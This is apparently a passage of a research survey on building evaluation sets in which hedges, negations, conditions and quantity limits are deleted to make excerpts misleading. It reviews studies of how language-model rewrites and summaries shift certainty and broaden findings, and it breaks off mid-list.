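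On the other hand, conversational hedges are often just polite. Katerenchuk and Levitan give the example of a doctor who says "I think you need surgery immediately!" They treat "I think" as a sign of uncertainty, but acknowledge that many people would take the statement seriously without further thought. For those patients, deleting "I think" is harmless. Scientists can be polite in print too. Choi and colleagues point to the 1953 paper in which Watson and Crick wrote "We wish to suggest a structure" for DNA, and note that scholars have debated whether they were really being modest. Deleting "wish to" surely loses nothing, but deleting all of "We wish to suggest" and stating the structure as fact is more debatable.

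The next sentence may also repeat the hedge. Suppose the passage reads "The drug may reduce falls. Nobody has confirmed this yet." Deleting "may" misleads the reader if the excerpt stops after the first sentence, but if the excerpt includes the second, the reader still gets the warning. The BioScope and CoNLL annotations stop at the end of each sentence, so they can't identify these cases, and a person has to read the sentences that follow.

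Deleting "according to the manufacturer" can make an excerpt misleading or only insufficient, depending on the claim. The excerpt is misleading if the claim is "The drug reduces falls" and a reader would not take the manufacturer's word for it. If the claim is "The manufacturer says the drug reduces falls", the excerpt is insufficient because it no longer supports the claim. Language models may be poor judges of this type of item. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that models deciding whether to grant someone access to a system discounted claims with "probably" but mostly treated attributed claims, and claims with "reportedly", like flat statements.

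A sentence may have two hedges where one seems enough, as in "The drug may possibly reduce falls". Under the competition's rule, the sentence still counts as uncertain without "possibly", because one cue is sufficient. But the second hedge may lower the reader's confidence further. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had a language model compare radiology sentences in pairs and calculated a certainty score for each sentence from the results. A sentence with "could" scored 0.12, while one with "could possibly" scored 0.00038. The two sentences described different findings, so the extra hedge may not explain the whole gap.

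### How often language models change certainty

Belem and colleagues' main subject was what happens to certainty when a language model rewrites a text. They suppose that every text x expresses some degree of certainty c(x) between 0 and 1, and define the change as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. *Certainty distortion* is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ.

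c(x) can't be measured directly from a text, so they estimated δ by comparison. They showed GPT-5.4-mini the source and the rewrite, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B", and asked which communicated its main finding more confidently. The five possible answers ran from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They asked again with the texts in the opposite order. If the two answers favoured the same text but differed in strength, they kept the weaker answer. If the answers favoured different texts, they counted a tie.

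As a check on this judge, people recruited online compared 240 pairs of texts on the same scale. After exclusions, 129 annotators remained, each of whom had judged 20 pairs. Agreement among them was low, with a Krippendorff's α of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People differ about which of two similar sentences sounds more certain. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the low agreement, because participants first had to choose the majority's answer on at least four of five practice examples.

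The model's judgments had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 between a typical annotator's judgments and the average of the others. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The model therefore predicted the group's opinion better than a typical annotator did. That justifies using it in place of one annotator, but 0.47 is too low for it to replace a panel.

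Belem and colleagues then had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
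| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models made sentences more certain at least 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama on the scientific sentences, which they strengthened and weakened about equally often, and Llama on radiology, where it weakened more sentences than it strengthened. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of the news rewrites, well below Haiku's figure, but the full GPT-5.4 changed it slightly more often than the nano version. Human-written news articles about the same findings differed in certainty from the papers in 23.9% of cases, although the journalists were not following the same instructions.

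The errors can accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences and then paraphrased its own output, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one chain, the wording about tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present". An explicit instruction to preserve the degree of certainty, added to two more general warnings, reduced distortion in news rewriting from 64.3% to 41.9%. With the instruction, increases and decreases in certainty were about equally common.

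Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source, as one would expect if models drop hedges to save space. But in the news task, several models still increased certainty in about 45–55% of rewrites within one word of the source's length. Models often swap one expression for another, such as replacing "provide evidence that" with "have discovered that". A test set made purely by deletion would contain none of these substitutions.

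### Test pairs with a known change in certainty

Before studying real rewrites, Belem and colleagues built a set of artificial ones to test which measures of certainty worked. This is the existing test set closest to one made by deleting hedges. They took 400 sentences reporting scientific findings and had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edit each one in three ways, to sound less certain, more certain or equally certain, while changing as little as possible. To weaken a sentence, the models typically replaced "is" or "showed" with words such as "may" or "appears". To strengthen one, they added words like "definitely" or replaced "suggests" with "demonstrates". The median edit involved three or four words for weakened sentences and two for strengthened ones.

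Three of the researchers checked 150 pairs by hand. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for the pairs with an intended change but 0.22 for the pairs meant to be equal. This suggests that annotators will find it harder to agree on a test set's harmless deletions than on its misleading ones.

Two older kinds of classifier, both trained on human ratings of scientific sentences, detected when a sentence became weaker but mostly failed to detect when it became stronger. They score each sentence separately, and their scores were already near the maximum. One gave "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis" a 0.997 probability of being certain. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised this only to 0.999.

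This failure may be less serious for hedge deletion than it seems. As with Truong and colleagues' hedged sentences, the weakened version can serve as the passage and the original as the excerpt. Because these classifiers score the two texts independently, reversing a pair only reverses the sign of the difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, one classifier's median score fell by 1.03 when the editing models weakened a sentence, so it would rise by 1.03 in the reversed pair. However, the classifier was unreliable on real rewrites, and detected no difference when "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size".

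Comparing the two texts directly worked much better. When told to reason step by step, GPT-5.4-mini recognised 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It did worse on pairs of equal certainty, calling only 62 of 100 a tie, compared with 73 without the reasoning. Belem and colleagues read its explanations and found that it often acknowledged that a difference was minimal but chose one text anyway. They suggest that this was partly because they had not told it how large a difference had to be to count.

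### Choosing a threshold

Deleting "may" makes a statement sound more certain, rather than reversing it as deleting "not" does. To give each item a yes-or-no label, the test set's designers therefore need to decide how much added certainty makes an excerpt misleading, and they need to do so before anyone starts labeling.

The answer can't come from δ alone, because δ compares the excerpt with the passage and ignores the claim. Suppose that the passage (P), the excerpt (E) and the claim (C) all concern the same statement, and that a text supports a claim if it expresses at least as much certainty. The excerpt is then misleading when

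c(E) ≥ c(C) > c(P).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passage "the drug may reduce falls" has a certainty of 0.5 and the excerpt "the drug reduces falls" has a certainty of 0.9. The excerpt is misleading as evidence for the claim "The drug reduces falls", which has a certainty of 0.9, because the passage doesn't support that claim. It is not misleading for the claim "There is some chance that the drug reduces falls", which has a certainty of 0.3, because the passage supports that claim too. In both cases, δ is 0.4.

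In practice, c(C) should exceed c(P) by some minimum amount t, or trivial differences in wording will produce "misleading" items. The choice of t can change the results greatly. When Belem and colleagues counted only the rewrites that their judge had rated "clearly" more or less certain, the distortion rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%, even though the rewrites and judgments were the same. Four of the five models still strengthened sentences more often than they weakened them, so the threshold affected the size of the bias more than its direction.

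A test set could reasonably label an item "misleading" only if the excerpt supports the claim and most annotators, shown the passage and the claim, say that the claim is clearly more certain than the passage. Items in the "slightly" category could go into a separate group, since a detector that disagrees with their labels may not be wrong. With agreement as low as 0.25, publishing the individual votes would also be wise, so that other researchers can apply a different threshold without collecting new judgments.

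## Deleting negations and getting their scope right

Deleting a negation usually reverses a statement, so annotators can judge more easily than with hedges whether the change matters. Working out what a negation applies to is harder, because "not" affects only part of a sentence, and the word that negates a sentence is sometimes in a heading above it.

### Cue, scope and focus

Like hedges, negations have cues and scopes. According to *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), "not" makes up 57% of negation cues and "no" another 21%. A program that handles only those two words would miss about a fifth of negations.

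Annotation schemes differ on what falls within a negation's scope. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) explains that annotators of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories included the subject of the sentence, while the BioScope annotators left it out. In the drug sentence, the Conan Doyle scheme would include "most trials", so a test-set maker who relied on those annotations could adopt the weaker reading, which allows that the trials split evenly.

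The focus is the part of the scope that the writer mainly intends the reader to take as false. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) gives the example "They didn't release the UFO files until 2008". The focus is "until 2008", and readers conclude that the files came out in 2008. In speech, stress often marks the focus, as in "Your kids don't *hate* school", which suggests that they merely dislike it. Print usually loses the stress, so two annotators can disagree about what a sentence implies. As of 2021, no collection marked both scope and focus, so test-set makers would probably have to judge the focus themselves.

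### Removing a cue, changing its scope, and cutting it off

If an editor removes "not" from the drug sentence, software that compares the negation words in the two texts will detect the deletion.

The same software would not detect a change of scope. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) uses a Wikipedia passage about a house fire that destroyed nearly all of a musician's possessions "with the exception of" a guitar and a car. Deleting "a guitar and" leaves the negation cue in place, but the excerpt then supports the claim that the guitar burned.

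An editor can also leave the negation cue outside the excerpt. In 2021, Google's answer box for people asking what to do about a seizure listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The source, a University of Utah Health page, listed these as things *not* to do, but the box omitted the words "do not". *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) reproduces a screenshot of the box. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Seizure First Aid* warns against putting anything in the person's mouth because they could clench their jaw and break it.

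The answer box contained clues that "do not" was missing. It included a warning that an object in the mouth "can cause tooth or jaw injuries", and its advice to give food or water included the phrase "until they are alert again", which makes sense only after "do not". A calm reader might have noticed, but people who search for seizure advice are often in a hurry.

A test-set maker can imitate this error by copying items from a list without the heading above them, such as "Do not:", "Avoid" or "Common myths". The items are often complete instructions, so they need no grammatical repair. The rule-based editors described earlier would miss these cases because they look for a cue in the sentence they are editing. The passage in the test item must include the heading, or no detector could tell that the excerpt is misleading.

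### Hard cases

The table shows what happens when an editor deletes a cue from some common constructions without considering its scope.

| Passage | Deleted | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| I don't think the drug works | "I don't think" | The drug works |
| Side effects are not uncommon | "not" | Side effects are uncommon |
| Not all patients improved | "not" | All patients improved |
| The drug not only prevents falls but also strengthens bones | "not" | The drug only prevents falls but also strengthens bones |
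| A benefit is unlikely | "un-" | A benefit is likely |
| The trial failed to find a benefit | "failed to" | The trial found a benefit |
| They didn't release the files until 2008 | "didn't" | They released the files until 2008 |

In "I don't think the drug works", the negation grammatically belongs to "think", but most people take the sentence to mean "I think the drug doesn't work". A program that deleted "I don't think" as a conversational hedge would record a loss of uncertainty when it had reversed the speaker's opinion. With other verbs, such as "claim", the negation stays where it is, so "The researchers do not claim that the drug works" leaves open whether it does. Quoting only "the drug works" is misleading in both cases because neither sentence supports it, but only the first speaker disagrees with it.

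Two negations cancel out in classical logic, but only roughly in ordinary English. "Not uncommon" is a little weaker than "common". Deleting only "not" reverses the statement, but deleting both "not" and "un-" barely changes it. A program that deletes every negation it finds could therefore produce a harmless excerpt and label it misleading. Making the same edit deliberately would produce a useful example of a harmless deletion.

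Deleting "not" from "Not all patients improved" is misleading if the claim being checked is "Every patient improved". The deletion is harmless if the claim is "Some patients improved", because a typical reader of the original already infers that some did. Test-set makers should avoid the similar sentence "All patients did not improve", which can mean either that none improved or that only some did.

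In "not only", the "not" applies to "only" and doesn't deny what follows. One version of a CondaQA passage says aptitude tests showed that a man had an above-average IQ and that "not only could he read the questions", which means he could read. Deleting both words is harmless, but deleting "not" alone produces a strange sentence that a detector could easily spot.

Removing "un-" from "unlikely" produces a stronger claim than "not unlikely", since a drug with an even chance of working is neither likely nor unlikely to work. "Unlikely" also expresses uncertainty, so the record of the deletion should list it as both a negation and a hedge. Software can't identify negative prefixes by spelling alone, because "important" starts with "im-" but contains no negation, and "invaluable" means extremely valuable.

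Some negative verbs are easier to delete than others. "Failed to find" becomes "found" after a small repair, but deleting "lacked" from "The trial lacked a control group" leaves the sentence without a verb. An editor would have to substitute "had", which is no longer a deletion. Negative nouns can be easier to delete. Ravichander and colleagues quote the Wikipedia sentence "In the absence of oxygen, the citric acid cycle ceases". Deleting "the absence of" gives "In oxygen, the citric acid cycle ceases", which is grammatical and false.

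Without its negation, the sentence about the UFO files implies that their release ended in 2008 instead of beginning then. The excerpt is misleading if the claim is that people could read the files in 2005, but not if the claim is that the files first came out in 2008, because the excerpt doesn't support that claim. In a similar CondaQA sentence, a young emperor could not use his powers "until" he came of age. An annotator changed "until" to "once" and left "not" in place, so the sentence now meant that he lacked power as an adult instead of as a child.

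### CondaQA's edits and consistency score

CondaQA is a set of 14,182 questions and answers about Wikipedia passages that contain negations, with over 200 different cues. Ravichander and colleagues paid people online to edit each passage in three ways:

- A *paraphrase edit* expresses the negated statement differently without changing its meaning, such as "rare" for "uncommon".
- A *scope edit* changes what the cue negates.
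- An *affirmative edit* undoes the negation.

The workers also changed other parts of the passage where necessary to keep it consistent. They then wrote at least three questions about what the original negation implied, and answered each one for the original passage and all three edited versions. One possible question is whether the musician could play his guitar after the fire.

The four versions of a passage with the same question form a bundle. A model gets credit for a bundle only if it answers correctly for every version. If aᵢⱼ is 1 when the model is right about version j of bundle i and 0 otherwise, its consistency over N bundles is

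consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ₁ · aᵢ₂ · aᵢ₃ · aᵢ₄.

A program that always answered "No" would get 47.8% of the individual questions right but only 1.4% of the bundles. People scored 91.9% on individual questions and 81.6% on bundles. The best model in 2022, a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, scored 73.3% and 42.2%. Bundle scoring could also make a deletion-based test set harder to pass by guessing.

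That model often failed to react to a change of scope. When it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was also correct for the edited passage 63.2% of the time if the scope edit changed the right answer, and 91.0% of the time if it did not.

Affirmative edits changed the answer to 77.7% of the questions, and scope edits changed 70.6%. Undoing the negation therefore left the answer unchanged for more than a fifth of the questions, even though workers had written them to be about the negation. The test-set procedure described earlier should do better because the test-set maker writes the claim after making the edit. But a program that paired edited passages with existing claims and labelled every lost negation "misleading" might be wrong about as often.

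### Having a language model make the edits

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had an April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of CondaQA to see whether a language model could replace the human editors. One of the researchers checked 16 results from each promising prompt, then 114 from the best one. A valid affirmative edit had to be coherent and remove the negation from the original statement.

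| Type of edit | Valid with the human workers' instructions (16 edits) | Valid with the first new prompt (16 edits) | Valid with the final prompt (114 edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Affirmative | 81.3% | 75.0% | 98.2% |
| Scope | 25.0% | 50.0% | 88.6% |

The first new prompt for affirmative edits told the model to remove the cue and then polish the text, which is the natural way to describe a deletion. It failed in 4 of 16 cases. With the final prompt, the model first identified what the passage negated, then reversed the cue (for example, changing "rarely" to "often") while taking the negated content into account, and finally fitted the result back into the passage. Gill and colleagues also had the model generate several candidates and filter out bad ones. The samples of 16 are too small to show how much each change helped, but the whole procedure produced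 112 valid edits out of 114, which is a convincing result.

Scope edits needed ten rounds of revision. Having the model write a question whose answer was the thing being negated, and then edit the passage so that the answer changed, helped because the model had to identify the scope before changing it. Even so, about one edit in nine was invalid, so a person would still have to check the edits.

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare the generated edits with the human ones, without telling them which was which. They report that participants generally preferred the generated edits, but the preference was slight. In 31 comparisons for each type of edit, participants preferred the generated version by 10 to 6 for paraphrases and 12 to 11 for scope edits, and the rest were ties. Participants considered 83.9% of the generated affirmative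 edits valid, compared with 90.3% of the human ones. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simpler and followed the definitions more literally, whereas human workers sometimes added flourishes.

In the main experiment, the generated test was also easier on every measure for models from four of the six families. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse on the generated affirmative edits for no obvious reason. The next table comes from a variant of the experiment in which models saw each version of a passage in a separate chat. It shows accuracy for the unedited passages and consistency for whole bundles.

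| Model | Accuracy, human version | Accuracy, generated version | Consistency, human version | Consistency, generated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 67.8% | 79.7% | 27.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 81.4% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| o3-mini | 67.8% | 81.4% | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 81.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.1% | 83.1% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

Qwen2.5 had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the human version and the highest on the generated one. But the generated version had only 59 questions, and the models' scores on it differed by no more than two questions. This suggests that the generated version could hardly distinguish the models, more than that it favoured Qwen2.5.

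The difference in accuracy must come from the questions rather than the edits, because the unedited passages were the same in both versions. The generated questions averaged 18 words and the human ones 27. For a passage about which teeth adult manatees lack, the model generated a question about whether a canine tooth could belong to an adult manatee, while a person wrote one about an unknown skull with premolars. In a deletion-based test set, claims play the role of these questions, so having a language model write them could make the test too easy even if every edit is sound.

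All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer for 45–58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of the same prompts without negation. Even so, adding negation shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to later parts of the network that promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". Disabling these parts raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%.

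These small models date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do. They are more relevant to building a detector from a small model. Because the models responded to "not" even when they answered wrongly, a detector that compares its scores for the passage and the excerpt might detect a lost negation that it would miss by judging each text separately.

### Edited documents for search systems

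Search systems also need to distinguish a document that answers a query from one that says the opposite. Weller and colleagues turned CondaQA's scope and affirmative edits into 2,556 pairs of documents, with a query for each document. A system had to get both queries in a pair right, as in the test of Truong and colleagues' encoder. Most systems did worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 50.6%. Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that language models asked to reorder search results did considerably better, though still worse than people. Training on these pairs did not reliably help systems with a different set of negated queries, so the systems may have learned patterns specific to these pairs more than negation in general.

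Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, published a much larger collection. They started with short factual claims and documents that supported them. For each claim, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a contradictory version. It then found the words in a document that supported the original claim and rewrote only those words to support the contradictory one. In one case, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated", without adding or removing a "not". Of 116,842 attempts, 63,372 produced an edited document that passed the automatic checks. Attempts most often failed because the model couldn't find a supporting passage to edit.

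Abrishamchian and colleagues recorded how much of each document had changed, using five categories from under 2% of the characters to over 25%. This is worth copying because a detector that succeeds only on large edits may be reacting to the amount of rewriting. When the edit was under 2%, BM25, an older search method based on matching words, surprisingly did better than two newer methods that compare numerical representations of meaning. BM25 scored the original document above the edited one in 84% of pairs, while the newer methods did so in only 56–58%.

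BM25 probably ranked the originals higher because the rewriting had removed words that matched the query. It doesn't represent sentence meaning, so this result doesn't show that it can handle negation. It ranked the originals higher less often for the largest edits (61%).

The collection is more useful as an example of how to check edits. Llama had passed every published pair, but it was checking its own edits. Abrishamchian and colleagues repeated the check with Gemma 4 31B, a model from a different company. It rated 78% of the pairs as meeting all three criteria: the edited document no longer supported the original claim, did support the new one, and kept the surrounding context. On whether an original claim and its supposed negation could both be true, the two models' answers matched about as often as expected by chance (κ = 0.05).

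Two people also checked 120 pairs, half of them from groups that an automatic similarity measure had marked as doubtful or failing. One judged 90% of the negated claims to be real contradictions, and the other 78%. They disagreed much more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim, with one saying yes for 88% of pairs and the other for 58%. A deletion-based test set requires much the same judgment, because someone has to decide whether each passage supports the claim.

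## Deleting conditions and limits on quantity or population

Deleting a condition or a limit usually makes a statement apply to more cases than its author intended. The shortened sentence often reads smoothly, and whether it misleads depends heavily on what the reader already assumes.

### Why deleting an if-clause overstates

Someone who says "if p, q" is not committed to p, and is committed to q only if p holds. Kaufmann's *Conditionals without ‘if’* gives the example "If it is raining, Mary is at the office", which does not imply that Mary is at the office. Deleting the condition leaves "Mary is at the office", a claim the speaker did not commit to.

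"Provided that" and "as long as" work in the same way. "Unless" introduces an exception. In *Conditionals*, Bhatt and Pancheva (2017) adopt an analysis in which "Unless it rains tomorrow, I won't leave" means that I won't leave in any case except those where it rains. Deleting the unless-clause extends the statement to the exceptions, which are often the cases that matter most. If a leaflet states that a drug is safe unless the patient has kidney disease, the excerpt "the drug is safe" is most dangerous to patients with kidney disease.

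Some sentences state a condition without a word like "if". Bhatt and Pancheva's example is "Kiss my dog and you'll get fleas", which means the same as "If you kiss my dog, you'll get fleas". Health advice often has this form, as in "Take the drug daily and you will have fewer falls". Quoting only the second half of the sentence removes the condition, but a program that searches for "if" would miss it.

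### Deleting "only" from "only if"

Suppose that the rules of a grant state that "applicants can get the grant only if they live in Wales". Let p be "the applicant lives in Wales" and q be "the applicant can get the grant". The rule is

q → p,

which means that anyone who can get the grant lives in Wales. Without "only", the sentence becomes "applicants can get the grant if they live in Wales", or

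p → q.

Deleting "only" from "applicants can get the grant only if they live in Wales" supports the claim that every applicant in Wales qualifies, whereas the original rule leaves room for other requirements, such as a low income. Deleting the whole condition leaves "applicants can get the grant", which suggests that people in England can get it too. The record of the deletion should distinguish these two errors, since a detector could easily catch one and miss the other.

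Deleting "only" from "The drug reduces falls only if taken daily" does less harm, because most readers would already infer from the full sentence that daily use reduces falls. The excerpt omits the warning that less frequent use doesn't work. A test item about this deletion therefore needs a claim about whether meeting the condition is enough, and such claims occur more naturally in eligibility rules than in medical findings.

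### If-clauses that an editor can safely delete

Some if-clauses can be deleted without misleading the reader. Francez (2015), in *Chimerical conditionals*, explains that relevance conditionals, also called biscuit conditionals, imply their main clause. "There is beer in the fridge if you're thirsty" implies that there is beer in the fridge whether or not you are thirsty, so deleting the if-clause is harmless. "There is beer in the fridge if John remembered to go shopping" has the same form, but deleting its if-clause is misleading. Readers tell the two apart by knowing that shopping, unlike thirst, can affect whether there is beer in the fridge.

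If "then" sounds natural after an if-clause, the condition probably matters, because "then" suggests that the main clause fails in at least some cases where the condition does not hold. According to Bhatt and Pancheva, relevance conditionals don't allow "then", which is why "If you are thirsty, then there's beer in the fridge" sounds odd. But some genuine conditions also resist "then", so a condition may matter even if "then" sounds odd. One example is "If Mary bakes a cake, she gives some slices of it to John", where "it" has nothing to refer to unless Mary bakes. Unless-clauses also resist "then".

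Francez also describes sentences that allow both readings. A thief who plans to rob a museum asks an expert about the guards and is told "If you enter the museum from the south, there are no guards". The if-clause is a real condition if the thief is choosing between entrances, but it is closer to the one in the sentence about beer if the thief is deciding whether to go in at all. Both readings entail that the south entrance has no guards, but the excerpt "there are no guards" would mislead a thief who then used the north door. An if-clause can be essential even when it isn't a true condition, because it may supply a place or topic that the main clause needs.

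Several other if-clauses also need separate treatment:

- In "The trial tested if the drug reduces falls", "if" means "whether". Quoting "the drug reduces falls" is misleading, but what the excerpt has lost is the fact that this was a question.
- In "The drug reduces falls even if patients miss a dose", the main clause holds with or without the missed dose. Deleting the whole clause is harmless. Deleting only "even" turns a reassurance into what looks like a strange requirement.
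- In "If Fred is so smart, why didn't he get the job?", the speaker takes the if-clause as given, at least for the sake of argument. A scientific version would be "If the drug is already on sale, as the register shows, doctors can prescribe it". Deleting that if-clause loses an explanation but no real restriction.

Readers also ignore conditions that they assume are met. Few people would notice that "if the patient swallows it" had been deleted from a sentence about a tablet. A program can't detect these cases from the wording.

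### Conditions in another sentence

Conditions often appear some distance from the statements they limit, especially in official rules. *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) contains 3,427 questions about British government web pages, and 803 of the questions have at least one answer that holds only under stated conditions. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. The answer is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK. According to a later section of the page, she might not get the payment if another close relative of her husband is in work.

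An excerpt from the first section would include that section's "if" but still mislead Ann by omitting the exception. The collection is a good source of passages for a test set because annotators have already found the conditions, which can be far from the answer. The pages average about 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words). However, the annotators marked whole paragraphs or list items, so a test-set maker would still have to find the exact words to delete.

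The collection also accounts for conditions that the asker already meets. Each question comes with a short description of the asker, and annotators listed only the conditions that this description left open. Ann had mentioned her husband, so they did not list the requirement that she be the partner or a close relative or friend of the deceased. Sun and colleagues then created 325 more questions by rewriting descriptions to satisfy one of the listed conditions. If Ann had also mentioned that she was arranging the funeral in the UK, deleting that condition would no longer mislead her. A test set could use such pairs to compare a misleading deletion with a harmless one while keeping the passage and excerpt the same.

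People find these conditions hard to identify. Sun and colleagues gave annotators 80 questions, with instructions and ten examples but no extensive training. On questions with conditional answers, the annotators scored 74.7% for the answers alone and 48.3% when the score also included the conditions. The best of three systems in 2021 scored 45.2% and 4.7%. Those systems are now obsolete, but the human scores suggest that a new test set would need trained annotators.

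Researchers still use the collection. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses its 285 development questions because the official test set is not public, and reports results on 271 of them, leaving out the 14 that have no answer. *Chain of Condition* (2024) also uses ShARC, a set of short rule texts where the system may need to ask follow-up questions before answering yes or no. ShARC's passages would be easier to check by hand, but a condition in them can't be as far from the statement it limits.

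### "Some", "most", "at least" and "up to"

Deleting "some" from "some patients improved" leaves "patients improved", which has no stated quantity. Readers could think that most patients improved, although the excerpt doesn't strictly mean that all did. Whether it is misleading therefore depends on what quantity readers assume. Deleting "most" has a similar effect, but readers can't overestimate the proportion by as much.

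"At least" sets a lower limit, and deleting it can make a problem look smaller. "At least three patients died" becomes "three patients died", which supports the claim that no more than three died. A test set that contains only exaggerated benefits would not include this kind of error.

"Saves up to 47%" is a much weaker claim than "saves 47%", because "up to" sets an upper limit, but an experiment for the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, suggests that many readers barely notice the difference. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, showed shoppers one of three versions of a real advertisement for replacement windows. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The second omitted "up to". The third kept it and added that the average owner saved about 25%. The analysis included 114 or 115 people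 per version.

| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%", with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned "up to" when asked how much the ad promised | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Thought the ad implied that at least half of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Personally believed that all or almost all users would | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Average saving they expected users to see | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

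Deleting "up to" had no statistically significant effect on the last three measures. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the "up to" version did not consistently produce lower expectations. Deleting a whole sentence of context can matter more than deleting the qualifier next to the number. People who saw the advertisement without the sentence about average savings were about twice as likely to believe that nearly everyone would save 47%.

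These results make "up to" a difficult case for a test set. The FTC concluded that "up to" claims lead many consumers to expect the maximum, so the original advertisement was already misleading. If the claim is "Most users save about 47%", many readers would infer it from both the passage and the excerpt. Inferring it from the passage would be unjustified, because "up to 47%" is compatible with most users saving far less. The item is misleading by the definition used for test sets, but annotators who report their first impression might label it harmless.

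### Samples, places, dates and generic statements

Research findings usually come with limits on who took part, where and when. Suppose a paper reports that "among 212 nursing-home residents in Norway, the drug reduced falls". Deleting "in Norway" leaves a finding about nursing-home residents. Deleting the rest of the opening phrase leaves "the drug reduced falls", and changing the tense produces "the drug reduces falls". Whether deleting a restriction makes a sentence logically stronger depends on where the restriction appears, but readers may generalise further than logic permits.

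"The drug reduces falls" is a *generic statement*, or generic. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) defines a generic as a present-tense generalisation that has no quantifier, such as "many" or "75%", in its subject and describes a result as if it applied to a whole category. Generics are vague about quantity. "Children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children, and a few children who hate sweets don't make it false. An annotator therefore can't tell from the wording alone what a generic excerpt supports.

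The final change of tense is a separate edit from the deletion, and an editor could easily introduce it while repairing the grammar. "The drug reduced falls" describes a result from a study, while "the drug reduces falls" sounds like a general fact about the drug. If an item combines a deletion with a change of tense, nobody can tell which misled the reader. Editors should keep the original tense unless the item is meant to test the effect of changing it.

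Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, measured how readers respond to these differences. They presented 18 findings from psychology and medicine as generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how broadly each finding applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower. The differences are real but modest, equivalent to about one reader in three lowering their rating by one point.

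The ratings also depended on the reader's background. The 432 human participants included 192 laypeople, defined as people without a postgraduate degree. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Switching from a generic to the past tense also reduced psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. An earlier study of laypeople by Clelland and Haigh had found no difference between the two tenses. Researchers who label a test set may therefore mark changes of tense as misleading when the general public would draw the same conclusion from both versions.

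Language models would be a poor substitute for either group. ChatGPT-5 rated generics as applying more broadly than laypeople did by 0.25 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.53 points. The models' ratings fell less than laypeople's when the tense changed, if they fell at all. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant result, 6% of people chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its responses. DeepSeek usually chose "the study suggests", as most people did.

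### How often language-model summaries broaden research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study examined whether language models introduce generics and similar changes when they summarise research. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised full medical articles. The coders recorded whether the conclusions of each text contained any of three features:

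- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a generalisation in the present tense
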